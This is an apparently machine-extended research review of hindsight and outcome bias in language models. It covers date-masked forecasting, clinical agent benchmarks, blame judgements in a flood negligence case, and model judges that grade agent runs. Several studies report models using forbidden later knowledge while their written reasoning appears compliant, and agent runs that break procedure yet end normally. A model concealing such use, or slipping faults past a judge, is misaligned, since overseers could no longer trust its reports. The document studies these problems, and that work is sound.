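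In the wrong-date version, the same ten models' pessimism depended more on the date label than on the data. Telling a model that it is October 2008 therefore gets it to adopt that date, but does not remove its knowledge of what came next, because the date also brings up whatever the model has learned about the period.

Some of that knowledge is legitimate. Anyone forecasting in October 2008 knew that banks were failing, but that fact is missing from the masked data. Jia therefore describes the leak as knowledge of the period, not necessarily of the actual outcome. The distinction is important for a test of hindsight bias because only what people learned later contaminates a foresight estimate.

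Jia adds two memory tests. In the first, the model sees a masked snapshot and has to name its date. For months before its cutoff, GPT-5.5 named the right year every time, while Qwen3.6-27B did so 9% of the time. Deleting dates and names therefore doesn't guarantee that a strong model can't tell when a snapshot is from. In the second test, the model gets only a date and has to say what the market did next. This test adapts a method from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025), which gave Llama 3.3 70B the name Kodak, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020. The model put a probability of 0.9999 on "up", and the shares had roughly quadrupled at one point that day.

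However, a model that remembers an outcome doesn't necessarily use it. Llama 3.1 70B recalled the right direction for 68% of months before its cutoff but showed no date effect. A researcher who finds that a model can recall an outcome has reason to distrust its foresight estimate, but hasn't shown that the recall changed the estimate. The results also depend on technical settings. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision, its date effect fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, so an audit of one installation of a model may not hold for another.

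### Fake date tests: changing the date and forbidding later knowledge

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) combines a date with an explicit ban on later knowledge. The prompt gives the current interest rate, growth and inflation in the United States and asks for a forecast one year ahead. It comes in two versions with the same figures, one with the real date, for example 15 May 2005, and the other dated 15 February 2030. Both forbid the use of any knowledge from after a cutoff date, which in the first test is three years before the real date. A model that follows this instruction can use only the figures and general economics, so its forecasts should be the same for both versions.

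Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether models' forecasts changed when the same economic figures carried a 2030 date instead of the real one. They used 80 real dates between 2005 and 2025 and collected 100 forecasts per copy from each of three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth, and their forecasts for the two copies differed most around the 2008 crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008 with the real date, the models saw the start of a recession and forecast lower values. With the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its real-date forecast without mentioning any later event it was forbidden to use, so only a comparison of the two copies raised the suspicion of hindsight.

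Most of the forbidden knowledge that the models revealed in the first test came from the three years before the forecast and was already public by then. This shows that the instruction failed, but it is weak evidence that the models used the outcome. In the second test, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff up to the forecast date, and the models failed again. A difference between the copies in this test can come from legitimate background or from knowledge of the future. At least one answer clearly used knowledge of the future. When asked for an inflation forecast as of August 2008, Qwen3 Instruct cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

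A model might also react to the year 2030 for unrelated reasons. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for various future dates up to 2035. These forecasts mostly differed much less from one another than those for the real-date and fake-date copies did, though some of Qwen3's changed with the season. A model could also pass the test while using forbidden knowledge, as long as it used the same knowledge in both copies.

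### Whether a model can act as if it were earlier

Jia's models followed a date, but Eliseev and Seleznev's models did not follow a cutoff. These results are compatible because a model can follow a date by adding something to its answer, but to follow a cutoff it must leave out information that may already have shaped the answer.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models that were told to assume an earlier knowledge cutoff. They changed their answers as required in about 82.5% of cases when the question asked for the later fact itself, such as who is president, but in only 19.2% when the later fact mattered indirectly. For example, a model told to assume a 2018 cutoff should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, but one that still draws on its knowledge of the pandemic says 2021. Models trained to reason at length did better on these indirect questions,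 with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time. Judging how foreseeable an event was resembles the Olympics question, because the outcome can affect which early facts seem important without appearing in the answer.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On a selection of the same indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it just to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%.

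Hindsight experiments use probability estimates, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Models were more accurate on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones, and 52% of that difference remained when they were told to use only earlier knowledge. The exact share is uncertain because Zhang and Stadie's objection applies to comparisons between older and newer questions. But Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have seen the answers, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which could not. Their errors were similar on questions whose answers neither could have seen.

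Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether the model complied with the cutoff. In this study, 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning complied with it, yet these models kept a larger accuracy advantage on the older questions than the non-reasoning models did.

### When the case text contains the hindsight

An outcome can also reach a model that has never seen the case. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* audits tests in which an AI agent reads about a patient, orders examinations and makes a diagnosis. The patient description usually comes from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known. If the agent orders an examination that the patient never had, another model, the simulator, invents a result. The paper measures three ways hindsight can enter these tests, using 27,489 emergency admissions to an American hospital.

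| Channel | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the simulator's input | With and without the diagnosis | At most 1.4 points in how well the invented results pointed to the diagnosis |
| Later patient history in the simulator's input | Full record against sex and main complaint only | 1.4 to 5.9 points on a similar measure |
| Case text that the agent reads | Text based on the discharge summary against text based on records from arrival | 14.2 to 19.8 points in diagnostic accuracy |

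The text describing each case had a large effect on accuracy. Four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same 1,053 patients. They were right 25.4% of the time with a description based mainly on the emergency department's arrival record, 39.7% with a benchmark-style summary, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary. In a second group of patients, the benchmark-style summary and the discharge history again led to higher accuracy than the arrival-based description, by 11.1 and 18.1 percentage points respectively.

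Deleting the names of diagnoses did not reduce the gap. Other words still revealed the diagnosis, such as "melena", the black stools that point to bleeding in the gut. A patient may have reported this on arrival, or the doctor may have included it because it turned out to matter. The hospital's data contain no bedside doctor's notes from arrival, so some of the missing information was probably available at the time. The gap is therefore an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

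In experiments on hindsight bias, a discharge summary with the diagnosis removed is therefore not a true foresight condition, because it raises the model's first estimate just as memory does in the merger example. Notes written before the diagnosis would avoid the problem.

### More information is not hindsight bias

A model can do better with the complete case without having misjudged anything. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) compared two ways for DeepSeek V3.2 to gather evidence on 181 patients. In the prospective version, the model requested one piece of evidence at a time without knowing what it would show. In the retrospective version, it saw all the findings but not the diagnosis, and ranked the most useful ones. In both versions, a fresh model call then diagnosed each patient from the initial description and the evidence gathered.

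After three requests, the prospective version reached the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases. The retrospective version, which was given the top three findings from the completed case, did so in 73.5%. Part of the gap arose because requests could fail or repeat earlier ones, so three requests yielded only 2.09 new facts on average. When Ling gave the retrospective version the same number of facts, its accuracy was 63.0%, still about 30 points above the prospective version's.

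The remaining gap comes mainly from a difference in information. Suppose a doctor can order ten tests and only one will come back abnormal. Someone who has seen all ten results can pick the abnormal one immediately, while the doctor has to guess which test to order. Ling acknowledges that hiding the diagnosis does not remove this advantage. In addition, the model had diagnosed all 181 patients correctly from the complete case, which favours the retrospective version.

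Neither version included a question about how foreseeable the diagnosis had been, so neither could show hindsight bias. Researchers could test for it by also asking how often a model limited to three requests would reach the right diagnosis. If one copy of the model answered after seeing only the initial description and another after seeing all the findings, the difference between their answers would be a hindsight shift. Comparing both answers with the observed rate of 33.1% would show which was more accurate.

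## Blame and negligence judgements after a harmful outcome

A court hearing a negligence case has to set the known outcome aside and judge what was foreseeable without it, which Fischhoff's students failed to do. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, many legal systems find a defendant criminally negligent only if the defendant caused harm by breaching a duty of care and it was foreseeable that the act would endanger others. Foreseeability depends on what could be predicted ex ante, before the outcome was known. But trials usually take place because some harm has occurred, so judges and jurors assess it ex post.

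In law, a verdict of negligence also depends on an estimate of risk, so a small change in the estimate can reverse the verdict. If a defendant is negligent whenever the foreseeable risk was above 10%, a juror whose estimate rises from 8% to 12% on hearing about the accident now finds against the defendant. A similar shift can change a language model's answer when it is asked whether somebody acted negligently.

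### How harm leads to blame in people

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested mock jurors with this 10% threshold. Participants considered whether a city should pay someone to tend a drawbridge in winter, given the risk that a blockage at the bridge would flood property along the river. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) traces the story to a 1964 federal appeal involving the Kinsman Transit Company. One group heard the evidence at an administrative hearing before any flood, and another heard parallel evidence at a trial after one. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the foresight group said the city should hire bridge tenders, while 56.9% of the people who knew about the flood said it should have done so. A warning from the judge about hindsight made no real difference. Some of the gap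 may come from other differences between a hearing and a trial.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants in total, on judgements ranging from probability to punishment. In the main story, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection before, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In the neutral ending, the river stays low all season. In the bad ending, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses within hours, and a worker and his two children die. Each participant read one ending and answered six questions.

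| Judgement | What participants rated | Effect of the bad ending | Effect when they had estimated the risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | How likely a flood was "from an objective point of view" | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subjective probability | Whether she had good reasons to expect no flood (scale reversed) | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Recklessness | Whether she was aware of a substantial risk | 0.33 | 0.12 |
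| Negligence | Whether she should have been aware of one | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Blame | How blameworthy she is for not installing the protection | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Punishment | How much punishment she deserves | 1.18 | 0.83 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and all except the 0.12 are statistically reliable. The last column comes from a separate group of 175 people, who estimated the risk before reading the ending and then answered all six questions. Estimating first seems to have helped a little, but the difference between the two groups was too small to be reliable.

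Kneer and Skoczeń explain the effect on blame as a chain:

**harm → higher perceived probability of harm → more perceived negligence → more blame**

Readers who learn of the flood think Ms Russel had more reason to expect one. If the risk was higher, it is more plausible that she was negligent, meaning that she should have been aware of the risk, and someone more negligent deserves more blame. On this account, only the first step is a mistake, because the others would be reasonable if the risk really had been higher.

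A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgement, supports the chain. Once the analysis included subjective probability and negligence, the outcome had no reliable effect of its own on blame. But only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment passed through those two judgements, and the rest was direct.

Mediation analyses can mislead here, because every participant answered the questions in the same order and may have tried to stay consistent with earlier answers. A further experiment gives better evidence because it kept the story's ending from changing probability judgements. Participants also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The ending then had no reliable effect on either kind of probability judgement or on negligence, and its effect on blame fell to 0.38. Its effect on punishment remained at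 0.63. Kneer and Skoczeń found a similar pattern in a second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection.

### The flood case put to language models

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the flood story to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, all now several generations old. They repeated the version in which people estimate the risk first. Each model gave two estimates based on the story alone, then received those estimates again with one of the two endings and answered the six questions. They instructed each model to reply with numbers only, without explaining its reasoning.

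Of 100 attempts per model, Almeida and colleagues could use 99 from GPT-4, 77 from Claude 2.1, 54 from Llama 2 and 28 from Gemini Pro. The ending changed all six ratings in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, by 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. The largest effect among people in this version was 0.83. Claude 2.1's effect was 5.77 for negligence, 4.47 for blame and 2.86 for punishment.

The ending changed Gemini Pro's two probability ratings by 3.00 and 2.70 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on its other four ratings. If that result is genuine, the chain stopped after its first step. But the result rests on only 28 usable answers, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that the model was not responding to the task properly. In the other three models, the ending had large effects on every question. This is consistent with the chain but doesn't establish it, because a model that simply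 gives harsher numbers after reading about deaths would produce the same results, and the study includes no mediation analysis for models.

Another problem with Llama 2's results is that its risk estimates already differed between the two groups before either ending appeared, when the prompts were still identical. The difference could be due to chance, or to discarding unusable answers if one ending led to more of them than the other.

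Almeida and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which participants see both endings side by side, one for Ms Russel and one for a Ms Miller, and rate both women. When Kneer and Skoczeń ran it with 84 people, they found effects of 0.49 on blame and 0.63 on punishment, both well below the figures for people who saw one ending. The other four effects were small. On each question except punishment, more than 60% of participants gave the two women identical ratings. Kneer and Skoczeń use the side-by-side comparison as a test for bias. They reason that if people stop making a distinction once they can see that only the outcome differs, the distinction was a mistake by those people's own standards.

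Results with this design varied by model. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed reliably between the two women, but it still assigned much more blame and punishment after the flood. The outcome's effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings fell from 5.77 to 1.73, while its effect on blame ratings grew from 4.47 to 6.37. For Llama 2, five of the six effects were larger than before.

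The equal ratings don't show that GPT-4 corrected itself on reflection, because it rated both women in one reply and could have copied its first number. It also put the objective probability at 50% for both in all 99 usable trials, which looks more like a default answer than an estimate for a river that had flooded two years earlier.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no repeat of the flood experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent studies do not vary the outcome. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists hindsight bias among the weaknesses of human judges, but tests models for other biases, such as the halo effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests how anger affects models' judgements of blame and punishment in cases of negligence and crime. When the researchers induced anger by altering a model's internal activity, models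 that reasoned before answering tended to become more punitive. With reasoning switched off, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. Although the study tested anger rather than outcome knowledge, its result is a reason not to assume that today's reasoning models would be less affected by the flood than GPT-4 was.

### Whether the models amplified the human effect

As with ratings of the heart operation, an effect measured in standard deviations can look large simply because the answers vary little. If the bad outcome raises the average blame rating by one point, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations when the standard deviation of the ratings is 2 points, but 2 standard deviations when it is 0.5 points.

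Models' ratings usually vary less than people's. In the flood experiment, the standard deviation averaged 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, and Almeida and colleagues say this partly explains the models' larger effects. If it explained them fully, the models' effects would be 1.62 / 0.88 = 1.84 times the human ones, which is 0.85 instead of 0.46 for negligence and 1.53 instead of 0.83 for punishment. The effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings was 5.77, far above 0.85, though its ratings may have varied much less than the average for the four models.

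The spread also depends on the temperature researchers choose, which controls how random the model's answers are. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 because earlier models had given nearly identical answers at the default. A lower temperature could have produced an even larger standardised effect from the same average ratings.

Almeida and colleagues show the average ratings only in a chart, but their published statistics are enough to calculate a minimum for the raw difference. For each judgement, they analysed 433 sets of answers together, 175 from people and 258 from models. They report an F statistic, which compares the difference between the endings with the variation among answers to the same ending. If about half of each group saw each ending, then

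F = N × difference² / (4 × residual variance)

where N is 433 and the residual variance is the variation that the ending and the type of judge leave unexplained. For negligence, F is 157.96. The confidence interval that Kneer and Skoczeń report implies a standard deviation of about 1.67 for people. Their answers alone therefore make the residual variance at least 1.15, even if the models' answers did not vary at all. This gives

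difference ≥ √(4 × 157.96 × 1.15 / 433) ≈ 1.3 points

for people and models combined. People's own difference was 0.77 points, so the average for the models must have been at least 1.6. The same calculation works for the other five judgements. The table gives all differences in points on the seven-point scale, to which Kneer and Skoczeń also converted the probabilities.

| Judgement | People's difference | Models' average difference, at least |
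|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Subjective probability | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| Recklessness | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Negligence | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| Blame | 1.01 | 2.1 |
| Punishment | 1.35 | 1.7 |

These minimums assume that the F statistics follow the standard calculation. They are averages in which every usable answer counts equally, so GPT-4 has the most weight and Gemini Pro the least. They don't support certain conclusions about any single model.

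"Amplify" is therefore a fair word for these four models taken together, because the bad ending moved their negligence and blame ratings at least twice as far as it moved people's. If the models' standard deviation on these questions was near the average of 0.88, the true ratio is between two and three, far below the twelvefold difference suggested by comparing Claude 2.1's 5.77 with the human 0.46. For punishment, the minimum is only 1.3 times the human difference, so reduced variance could account for most of the apparent amplification.

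Low variance persists in newer models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of decisions about medical care, found that models judged patients' responsibility for their illness much as people do, but that individual models often gave the same answer in most trials.

### When a harsher judgement may be justified

A larger effect of the outcome on ratings is a larger bias only if the outcome should not affect them. Philosophers discuss this question as moral luck, the idea that people can deserve more or less blame because of things they did not control. In an example from Kneer and Skoczeń, Frank and Su both drive carefully to work. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. If people are responsible only for what they control, Frank and Su are equally blameless. But people who hear about only one of the drivers tend to judge Frank more harshly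 than Su.

One defence of the harsher judgement is that the outcome is evidence, just as a failed operation is evidence about the surgeon. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, but they leave open whether the cause is hindsight bias or rational updating. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) argues that courts have never dealt systematically with outcomes as evidence, even though an outcome can bear on how likely a harm was and how good the decision was.

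The flood story leaves room for this. Suppose a reader thinks that the yearly flood risk at the farm is either 5% or 30%, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 17.5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher risk after a flood is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86

which raises the reader's estimate of the risk to about 26%. After a year without a flood, the probability of the higher risk is

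0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 0.42

which lowers the estimate to about 16%. Two perfectly rational readers with different endings would therefore be almost 11 percentage points apart. People's actual gap in objective probability was about 12 points in the version that the models repeated, if the 0-to-100 scale maps evenly onto the seven-point one. Rational updating could explain nearly all of it.

The models' gap is harder to defend. Their smallest gap, 1.7 points, corresponds to almost 30 percentage points. A reader who knew nothing about the river, and considered every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely, would estimate 67% after a flood and 33% after a dry year, a gap of 33 percentage points. But the story gives a good deal of information about the river, including that it flooded two years ago and has not flooded since.

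Updating is also a weaker defence of the negligence ratings, because they concern what Ms Russel should have known. A reader can learn from a flood that the river was more dangerous than they thought without learning that she had any sign of the danger. According to the bad ending, nobody saw the downpour coming, so a reader who takes this literally has little reason to think that she missed a warning.

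Kneer and Skoczeń's side-by-side test does not show whether people are biased or are updating their estimate of the risk. If two farms differ only in outcome, their risk was the same, and one flood and one dry year are evidence about both. A rational reader would therefore rate the two women equally side by side but differently when seeing only one of them, and so would a biased reader who noticed the inconsistency. The version with the expert witness is more informative. A reader who accepts the expert's 5% figure learns nothing more about the risk from the outcome, so the remaining effect of 0.38 on blame is probably not due to updating about the risk. However, more than half of the participants put the objective probability above 5%, so not all of them had accepted the figure.

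Another defence is that outcomes may matter morally even when they provide no new information, but few people seem to hold this view about blame after reflection. When participants in Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2019) compared a lucky and an unlucky agent directly, most judged them equally blameworthy. In Kneer and Skoczeń's two side-by-side experiments, only about a quarter of participants assigned different amounts of blame.

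Views on punishment are more divided. About half of participants gave the unlucky farmer a different punishment from the lucky one, even though they could see that only the outcome differed. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the ordinary idea of deserved punishment includes the outcome, perhaps because punishment has practical purposes such as deterrence. They still suspect that bias inflates the effect, which was nearly twice as large when people saw only one ending.

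A model that recommends a harsher punishment after a death may therefore be expressing a common moral view. GPT-4's blame ratings cannot be defended in the same way, because they differed sharply between the two women even when it judged them side by side, whereas most people's ratings did not.

### Possible sources of the effect in models

Models could have picked up the effect from human writing, in which commentators often blame whoever was in charge when something went wrong. They could also have learned it from research that describes the bias. Almeida and colleagues doubt that memorised answers explain the results, because the flood study was very recent when they ran their experiment. If the models had been repeating the published numbers, the effect would also have been about as large as in people, but it was larger.

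*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether reading about a human bias makes a model show it. The paper studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, not hindsight bias. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B read about an invented study in which most people avoided bets with possible losses, or one in which most people accepted them. The models then decided whether to take the same bets.

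Both models' decisions shifted towards those of the people described to them. Yechiam and Tarabeih summarise the decisions with a coefficient that is 1 when losses and gains count equally and 2 when losses count double. Qwen's coefficient was 1.74 when the people described were cautious and about 0.94 when they were bold. The size of the invented study, 43 or 10,583 participants, made almost no difference, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of what people in general do.

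In another experiment, the models read the summary of a research paper before deciding. When the paper reported strong loss aversion in people, with a coefficient of 1.96, GPT-4o's own coefficient was 1.79. When the paper reported almost none, GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.04, close to its 1.09 without a paper. The first paper calls the weight that people give to losses disproportionate, but GPT-4o still gave losses more weight after reading the summary. Qwen's coefficient also rose, but only from 1.05 to 1.17.

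One weakness of the experiment with real papers is that the prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided". A model given this instruction and a paper on how people bet may simply be following the instruction when it bets as those people did. The models also had the paper in their context, whereas a model judging the flood case would have to rely on what it learned in training. To connect the two findings, researchers could give a model either a paper that reports strong hindsight bias or one that reports a failed replication, without telling it to rely on the paper, and then have it judge Ms Russel. If the gap between the endings changed with the paper, descriptions of the bias would be a plausible source of that gap.

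A simpler possibility is that some of the models' harsher ratings are a reaction to the distressing wording of the bad ending, with no change in how foreseeable the flood seemed. In that ending, the worker and his children "die a slow and painful death", while the neutral ending has grateful fruit pickers in new kitchens. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that negative content with no bearing on the moral question made models disapprove more of other people's behaviour. These explanations could be tested with a version in which the river stays low but the family dies in an unrelated accident. If blame for the missing flood protection rose there too, knowledge of the flood could not be the reason.

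## Model judges that grade reasoning and agent runs

A model judge is a language model that grades the work of a person or another model. Developers use model judges to score systems on benchmarks, supply rewards in training and check AI agents. Agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system. The judge's prompt contains an instruction, the original task and the work to be graded. The judge replies with a score or picks the better of two pieces of work.

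A model judge's prompt usually includes both the steps and their result. A maths solution ends with an answer, and an agent run, the record of one attempt at a task, often ends with a message such as "Your refund has been issued". The judge may rate the earlier steps higher after reading this message, as students in Baron and Hershey's study rated a physician's decision higher when the patient survived.

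A judge shows outcome bias when it grades the same steps differently because of the result. A high grade for a careless run that ended well can have other causes. The judge may have missed the fault because it was not visible in the prompt or because the judge did not recognise it. The judge's instructions may also have been to grade only whether the task succeeded, in which case the high grade is correct.

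### Separating the result from the process

In an invented example, an agent has to order a spare part that must arrive by Friday. In the sound run, it looks up the delivery records of three suppliers and picks the best one, which delivers on time 95% of the time. In the unsound run, it orders from the first supplier on the list without checking, and this supplier delivers on time only 60% of the time. Each run has two versions that differ only in the last line, which reports that the part arrived either on Thursday or on the following Monday. The judge has the delivery records and grades the agent's choice of supplier from 0 to 10, in a fresh session for each version.

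| Invented grades | Part on time | Part late | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checked the suppliers | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Agent did not check | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of the process | 3 | 4 | |

Averaging over the rows and columns gives

**outcome effect = [(9 − 7) + (6 − 3)] / 2 = 2.5 points**

**process effect = [(9 − 6) + (7 − 3)] / 2 = 3.5 points**

This judge gives higher grades to the better process, but it also has an outcome bias, because the delivery date adds nothing to what the records already showed about the risk. A judge that gave all four versions a 9 would have an outcome effect of zero, but it would have missed the failure to check. If a judge gave every punctual part a 9 and every late one a 3, it would be grading only success. We can't tell from the grades whether such a judge is extremely biased or was following a prompt that seemed to call for grading success,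 so the prompt has to state clearly that the grade is for the quality of the choice. Two further versions without the last line would show whether success raises grades or failure lowers them.

Comparing the grades of real successes and failures cannot replace this test. Suppose there are 100 sound runs and 100 unsound ones, and a judge without outcome bias gives every sound run 8 and every unsound run 4. The part arrives on time in 95 of the sound runs and 60 of the unsound ones. The on-time runs then average (95 × 8 + 60 × 4) / 155 = 6.5, and the late runs average (5 × 8 + 40 × 4) / 45 = 4.4. The 2-point gap arises only because sound runs succeed more often.

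Non-exhaustive literature searches up to early December 2026 found no study that changes only the result shown to a model judge. The closest case comes from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested judges that can use tools to inspect an agent's work. Two judges examined the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One, which had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert, failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. The false assessment added an opinion about the run but did not change its result, so the example shows deference to authority rather than outcome bias.

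*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) keeps the question and answer fixed, shows or hides the reasoning, and measures how the judge's verdict on the answer changes. A test of outcome bias needs the reverse, with the reasoning fixed and the answer varied. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, defines nine ways to damage an agent run, one of which alters what a tool returned. Altering the output of the last tool call could change the run's result without changing the agent's actions. But KC reports no results for the nine faults, and the scoring counts the altered run as worse by definition, whereas an outcome test needs two runs that deserve the same grade.

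### When the result should count

Grading by outcome is appropriate when the goal is to measure success. A customer may only want to know whether the money arrived, and a benchmark may only be intended to measure how many problems a model solves. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes outcome-based evaluation as the easiest and most common method for testing reasoning. However, this method also gives credit when a model makes a mistake and reaches the right answer by luck. Process-based evaluation counts a solution as correct only if its steps are also sound.

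A judge can also grade the answer and the reasoning separately. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses one rubric that scores the chosen option 0 or 1, regardless of the explanation, and another that scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 5. Separate rubrics make clear what each grade means, but they don't prevent outcome bias, because the chosen option can still influence the reasoning grade if the judge sees it.

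As with the surgeon's failed operation, the result can be evidence even when the question is about the steps. Suppose a judge cannot follow a long solution to a question with four options. Half of all such solutions are sound and always reach the right answer, while the flawed ones reach it a quarter of the time. If the answer is right,

P(sound, given a right answer) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

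and if it is wrong, the probability is zero. Once the judge has checked every step itself, the answer tells it nothing more about the reasoning.

Maths problems are poorly suited to the test with four versions because a sound derivation cannot end in a wrong answer, so one of the versions could not exist. Deliveries, investments and medical treatments fit better because chance affects how they turn out. A researcher could still use maths by taking a flawed solution whose errors the judge can find and changing only a note that says whether its answer matched the official one.

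### Broken reasoning behind a correct answer

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) includes an early test of whether model judges notice bad reasoning. The test is part of CALM, a catalogue of 12 biases in model judges. One of these is "fallacy oversight", defined as ignoring logical errors in the steps and looking only at whether the final result is correct.

The test uses 500 questions from two maths collections and one science collection. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers with the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. It then rewrote the better answer to make its logic completely chaotic while keeping the final result the same. A judge compared the two answers before and after this change.

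For most biases in the catalogue, Ye and colleagues report a robustness rate:

**robustness rate = share of verdicts that stay the same after the change**

In the fallacy test, a changed verdict counts as correct, because the judge should switch to the other answer once the reasoning is broken. Claude 3.5 switched in 98.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 98.4%, GLM-4 in 97.9%, GPT-4-Turbo in 96.9%, Qwen2 in 93.5% and ChatGPT in 91.7%.

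These rates are high partly because the faults were crude. One rewritten solution calculates the price of a pen using unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. A judge can reject such a text as nonsense without checking any steps, so the test gives little evidence about whether a judge would catch a subtle algebra mistake.

The test also can't detect outcome bias, because both answers reach the correct result before and after the change. It does rule out that the judge looked only at the final answers, since it would then have had no reason to change its verdict. The few failures are best explained as missed faults.

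Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated nine of the CALM tests in October 2026, using the same broken answers. They tested two judges from the original study and five current ones. They also sent every original prompt twice to see how often a verdict changes by chance, and calculated

**overlooked flaws = share of verdicts unchanged after the reasoning was broken − share changed by mere repetition**

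For GPT-6.1 Sol, this gives 8% − 1% = 7%. The last column of the table is the share of verdicts on the maths and science questions that favoured the weaker answer before the better answer's reasoning was broken.

| Judge | Changed its verdict, as it should | Overlooked flaws | Preferred the weaker answer from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 35% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 1% | 1% |
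| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 2% | 2% |

The last column matters because the measure can overcount overlooked flaws. A judge that preferred the weaker answer from the start should keep that verdict when the other answer gets worse, but the measure counts the unchanged verdict as an overlooked flaw. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 8% of its verdicts and had favoured the weaker answer in about 6% of cases, so it may have overlooked the flaws in only about 2% of the broken answers. The same subtraction leaves about 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lukassen and colleagues classify a judge as biased on this test only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5%, and Gemini is the only current judge they classify that way.

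The rate of correct reactions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which CALM calls ChatGPT, fell from 91.7% in CALM to 62% in Lukassen and colleagues' test. One difference is that the CALM data always put the better answer first, while Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order. GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to favour whichever answer comes first, so after shuffling it more often preferred the weaker answer from the start. This effect accounts for at most 14 points of the 30-point drop.

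Current judges are far more sensitive to tone than to a claim about what most people prefer. Rewriting one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed 29% to 38% of their verdicts beyond chance. Falsely claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed only 1% to 6%, which suggests that the deference in the database example is not universal. Both the original CALM tests and the rerun measure missed faults rather than outcome bias, because none of the tests replaces a correct result with a wrong one.

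### Faults that never reach the final reply

An agent can break the rules and still end with a normal reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) studied such cases at a simulated customer-support desk. The written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility and refund the exact amount authorised. If the customer is not eligible, the agent must pass the case to a person.

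Mohammadi used a fixed script to produce correct runs, then made one change to a run's list of actions and replayed it, so that every tool response still came from the simulation. The payment tool will refund an order even if nobody has checked eligibility, so a run can violate the procedure and still end with the right result. The test set contained 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

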